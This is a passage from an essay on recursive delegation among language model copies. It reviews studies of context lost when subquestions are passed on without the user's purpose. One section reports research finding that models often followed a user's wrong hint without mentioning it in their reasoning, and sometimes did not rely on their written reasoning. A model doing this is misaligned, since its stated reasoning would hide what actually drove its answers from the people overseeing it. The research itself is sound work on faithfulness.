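But these experiments use copies of a language model, not of the person asking the question. If the woman gives her care home question to a team of models, even the model at the top has only what she typed. It has no memory of her mother and may not share her values. The setup is closer to HCHᴾ, in which predictions of a person replace the person, but companies train these models as general assistants, not to predict any one user. The experiments can show how meaning gets lost between identical readers,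 but not how much of it a human copy's memories would restore.

### Books summarized in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried an early version on novels. They trained GPT-3 to summarize books far too long for it to process at once. A program cut each book into pieces, and the model summarized the pieces, then the summaries, until only one summary was left. Each summary was usually five to ten times shorter than its input. The program also gave the model as many summaries of earlier pieces as would fit. This helped in early tests, but the model still had no information from later in the book.

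In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he wanted to marry her. Ought's judges made a similar mistake when they took "kids" to mean teenagers.

Wu and colleagues also worried that the final summary of a book could miss themes that build up through small details, such as a growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary. The final summaries often read like lists of events, and they scored lower than the summaries at any single step because errors accumulated from one step to the next. People who had read the book still gave about one in twenty of the best model's final summaries 6 out of 7.

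During training, raters compared each summary only with the text the model was given, so a rater who followed this rule had no reason to object to the marriage.

### Subquestions in separate conversations

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how a model performs when it answers subquestions without seeing the original question. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and compared three methods. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote and answered subquestions within a single conversation, so it could still see the original question. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh conversation.

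| Measure | Step by step | Subquestions in one conversation | Subquestions in separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separating the conversations lowered the score by 3.8 points, or about 46 of the 1,200 questions. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, and when it got no useful answer, it might repeat the subquestion.

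The second row of the table measures whether the model based its answer on its written reasoning. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is added to its reasoning, it was probably relying on something else. By this measure, models relied on their written reasoning most when they answered the subquestions in separate conversations.

For the last row, the user named a wrong answer as probably correct. The model never mentioned this hint in its reasoning but often followed it. When subquestions were answered in separate conversations, those conversations didn't include the hint unless a subquestion repeated it. If the losses in the table apply to the accuracy in its first row, then with the hint present the model would have been right about 73 per cent of the time using separate conversations and 57 per cent using a single one. This is a small version of the brother's letter example,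 since hiding the original question made the model much harder to mislead but slightly less accurate on questions without a misleading hint.

### Models that call themselves

Researchers have since built models that write their own calls to further copies. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can pause its work and start a new call, which begins with only the question passed to it. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes, the program discards the new call's working and adds only its answer to the parent's text. This setup is very close to weak HCH with bare questions.

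*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system with something like Ought's pointers. It stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model is given only a few facts about the input, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to inspect parts of it or send them to other calls. The table gives scores out of 100 for different limits on how deeply calls could be nested. GPT-5 sent its subquestions to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so only the Qwen3-Coder runs used one model throughout.

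| Top model | Task | No subcalls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Labeling and counting lines | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | Finding matching pairs of lines | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | Research in 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | Understanding a body of code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Labeling and counting lines | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
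| Qwen3-Coder | Finding matching pairs of lines | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Research in 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Understanding a body of code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-5 gained most on the two tasks that begin with labeling single lines, which can be done without knowing what the labels are for. Qwen3-Coder's scores fell with depth on some tasks, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to programming errors that spread through the calls, so the drop is weak evidence of lost meaning. The comparison also varies only the depth, not how much of the user's question each call receives.

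The model's score depends heavily on how it splits the problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 per cent by itself, 50.6 with subcalls, and 65.6 with subcalls and hints about how to divide the work. In mathematics, subcalls without hints lowered its score from 26.0 to 5.6, while subcalls with hints raised it to 32.0. Wentworth had said that people are bad at finding good splits, and GPT-5.2 also did much better when someone else suggested them.

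*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the system with other models, describes a failure that looks more like context loss. The task was to find a particular item in a long stretch of unrelated text. With two levels of calls, the model returned well-known mathematical and physical constants from its training instead of searching the text. One plausible explanation is that the lower calls received a request for a number without any indication that the number was in the text.

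### A book that became a song

A parent can also add something false to a subquestion. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on lists of facts to look up, such as the release years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. In one arrangement, a single model searched the web itself. In another, the top model couldn't search and had to write a subquestion for each item. It sent each subquestion to the same model in a fresh conversation, which could search but returned only its final answer.

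For facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements were right 77 per cent of the time. For newer facts, the single model was right 75 per cent of the time and the divided arrangement 66 per cent. The divided arrangement could make up to twice as many searches, so a shortage of searches can't explain the difference.

The request for release years listed the titles without saying that they were books. One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its copy when Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met" came out, and the copy correctly answered 2015. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked about a film. The copy saw the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, presumably because it had been told to find a film.

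Like the planner who took the interpreter's guess as settled, the copy couldn't tell that "song" was a guess. It also couldn't see the other four titles, which might have suggested that the whole list was books.

When GPT-5 named a medium in its first subquestion about a new book, the medium was right only 4 to 6 per cent of the time. When it searched for itself, the medium in its first search was right 63 per cent of the time. It gave the correct year for 60 per cent of the new books when it had to delegate and for 91 per cent when it worked alone. With older books, its additions were mostly correct and may have helped the copy find the right book. When a parent rewrites a question, the new wording therefore carries both its knowledge and its mistakes.

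The divided arrangement also lost information when copies returned their answers to the top model. When a website refused access, the single model could detect this and try another source. It got 73 per cent of the affected items right, compared with 54 per cent for the divided arrangement. The top model might send another copy to the same blocked site because the first copy hadn't reported the failure. Instructing copies to report such failures helped only a little.

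The effect of delegation varied widely between models. Delegation lowered GPT-5's score on new growth figures from 89 to 35 per cent, but it raised Qwen's score on new products by up to 25 points. Forced delegation did worse in 21 of 32 combinations of model, subject and period, and better in 10.

### Choosing what a helper sees

Of the recent studies, only *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to changing only the helper's context. It used 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of practical questions that often require web searches and work with files. A top model wrote instructions for helpers. In one condition a helper got only its instruction, in another it also got everything the top model had, and in a third it got a selection that the top model had made. The helpers' model, tools and standing instructions stayed the same.

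Ruan and colleagues report success rates of 86 per cent with no added context, 84 per cent with all of it, and 96 per cent with a selection. These averages don't fit their scores for the three levels of difficulty, which are consistent with 19, 27 and 4 tasks at each level respectively. Those scores would mean 42, 42 and 46 successes out of 50 for the three amounts of context, or 84, 84 and 92 per cent. The selection did best by either count, but its lead of four to six tasks could be luck.

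Full context was no better than none in this test, possibly because models tend to get worse as their input grows, so irrelevant text can cancel out the benefit of relevant text. The context was also mainly a record of earlier steps. Without it, a helper might repeat a failed search, which is a different problem from not knowing why the user wants the answer.

Splitting a task across separate conversations sometimes works better than using one long conversation. In *RobotUse* (2026), helpers worked on a robot's subgoals and sent short reports to a main agent. This succeeded in 45.0 per cent of 120 runs, compared with 40.8 per cent when one agent did everything in a single conversation. The difference is only five runs, but the short reports evidently included most of what the main agent needed.

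Much depends on whether the parent knows what to include. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in 33 models. Each model received a list of team roles, such as programmer and reviewer, and a shuffled set of facts and instructions. It then had to decide which facts and instructions each role needed. On average, the models got every role exactly right in 17 per cent of attempts. The best model, GPT-5.5, did so in 62 per cent.

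One item in each set was background that several roles needed. The 27 models analysed didn't give it to 12 to 39 per cent of the roles that did the work and 17 to 45 per cent of those that reviewed it, depending on how the team was organized. Reviewers went without it more often than workers in nine of the ten types of team, which would weaken checks against the original purpose. Sun and colleagues didn't run the teams, so the test doesn't show how often an omission would have spoiled the result.

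In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build AI agents for simulated businesses. In their standard setup, one model planned the work and a helper wrote the code, seeing only the planner's written instructions. In about 10 per cent of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields got lost between the two. The weaker models had more trouble with this, and the strongest had none. That suggests better models will lose fewer technical details, though a field name is easier to recognize as important than a personal detail such as a mother's fondness for digging.

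### Picking a meaning without asking

A helper that notices an ambiguous question could ask its parent about it, but models seldom ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognize many ambiguous questions when asked to check for ambiguity. When simply asked to answer, they did so without asking a clarifying question or refusing in 80 to 95 per cent of responses.

Wei Dai doubted that a node could detect an ambiguity. These models often could, but they didn't check for one while answering. A tree of models could therefore benefit from Collman's rule of asking about ambiguity at every step, with a separate call used only to list what else the question might mean.

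*ClarEval* (2026) reports that when programming assistants had only one turn to respond to an ambiguous instruction, their most common failure was to assume the likeliest meaning and carry on. For example, an assistant might take "clean up" the data to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Others asked questions too vague to get useful answers, such as "Can you provide more details?" In the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, a simulated client revealed its detailed requirements only when asked, and even Claude Opus 5 obtained only 65 per cent of them.

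These figures measure how often models fail to ask for clarification. They don't measure how often models misunderstand, since a model that picks a meaning without asking may well pick the right one. The closest figure to a rate of misreading comes from GPT-5, which named the wrong medium for at least 94 per cent of the new books where it named one. But the experimenters chose those titles because the model couldn't know them, so the rate for ordinary questions must be far lower.

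People also misread strangers' questions. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) studied exchanges on a Reddit forum. In one, someone asked why the TI-84 calculator is still "so huge", meaning its physical size, and got an explanation of its popularity. A model classified nearly 143,000 exchanges in which the asker had replied to an answer. The asker was satisfied in 11.9 per cent and dissatisfied in 9.4 per cent, and the rest were unclear. The asker was therefore dissatisfied in about 44 per cent of the clear cases. That overstates how often people misread questions, since askers may be more likely to reply when an answer misses the point, and an answer can disappoint for other reasons.

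The human answerers tended to settle on one meaning and negotiate from there, while models tried to cover many meanings in one answer. Covering many meanings helps if the parent has time to read the whole answer and knows which meaning she intended. If she can pass on only a few lines, she will probably leave out the other meanings.

### The missing comparison

Few studies isolate the effect of hiding a question's purpose. Radhakrishnan and colleagues came close in 2023, as did Ruan and colleagues more recently, though with only 50 tasks. Both studies used questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on who asks, so neither could show what happens when two people ask the same question but need different answers.

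An experimenter could start with pairs of users. One daughter wants a garden for her mother and another wants a nurse on duty at night, and both of their trees arrive at "Which of these three homes is best?" The same model would answer this fixed subquestion several times, each time with one of the following:

- no other text
- the parent's question
- every question up to the root
- the user's own account of why she is asking
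- irrelevant text as long as that account

Given only the subquestion, the model can be right at most half the time on average if the daughters need different homes. Any reliable improvement must come from the added context, and the irrelevant text would show how much the extra length lowers accuracy. In a second round, the parent model would write the subquestion, which would measure how much of the purpose it includes. In a third, the answering model could ask the parent one question.

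An experiment would need roughly 700 questions in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent, so fifty tasks would be too few. Models could answer that many quickly and cheaply, but finding enough people with real decisions to make would take longer.
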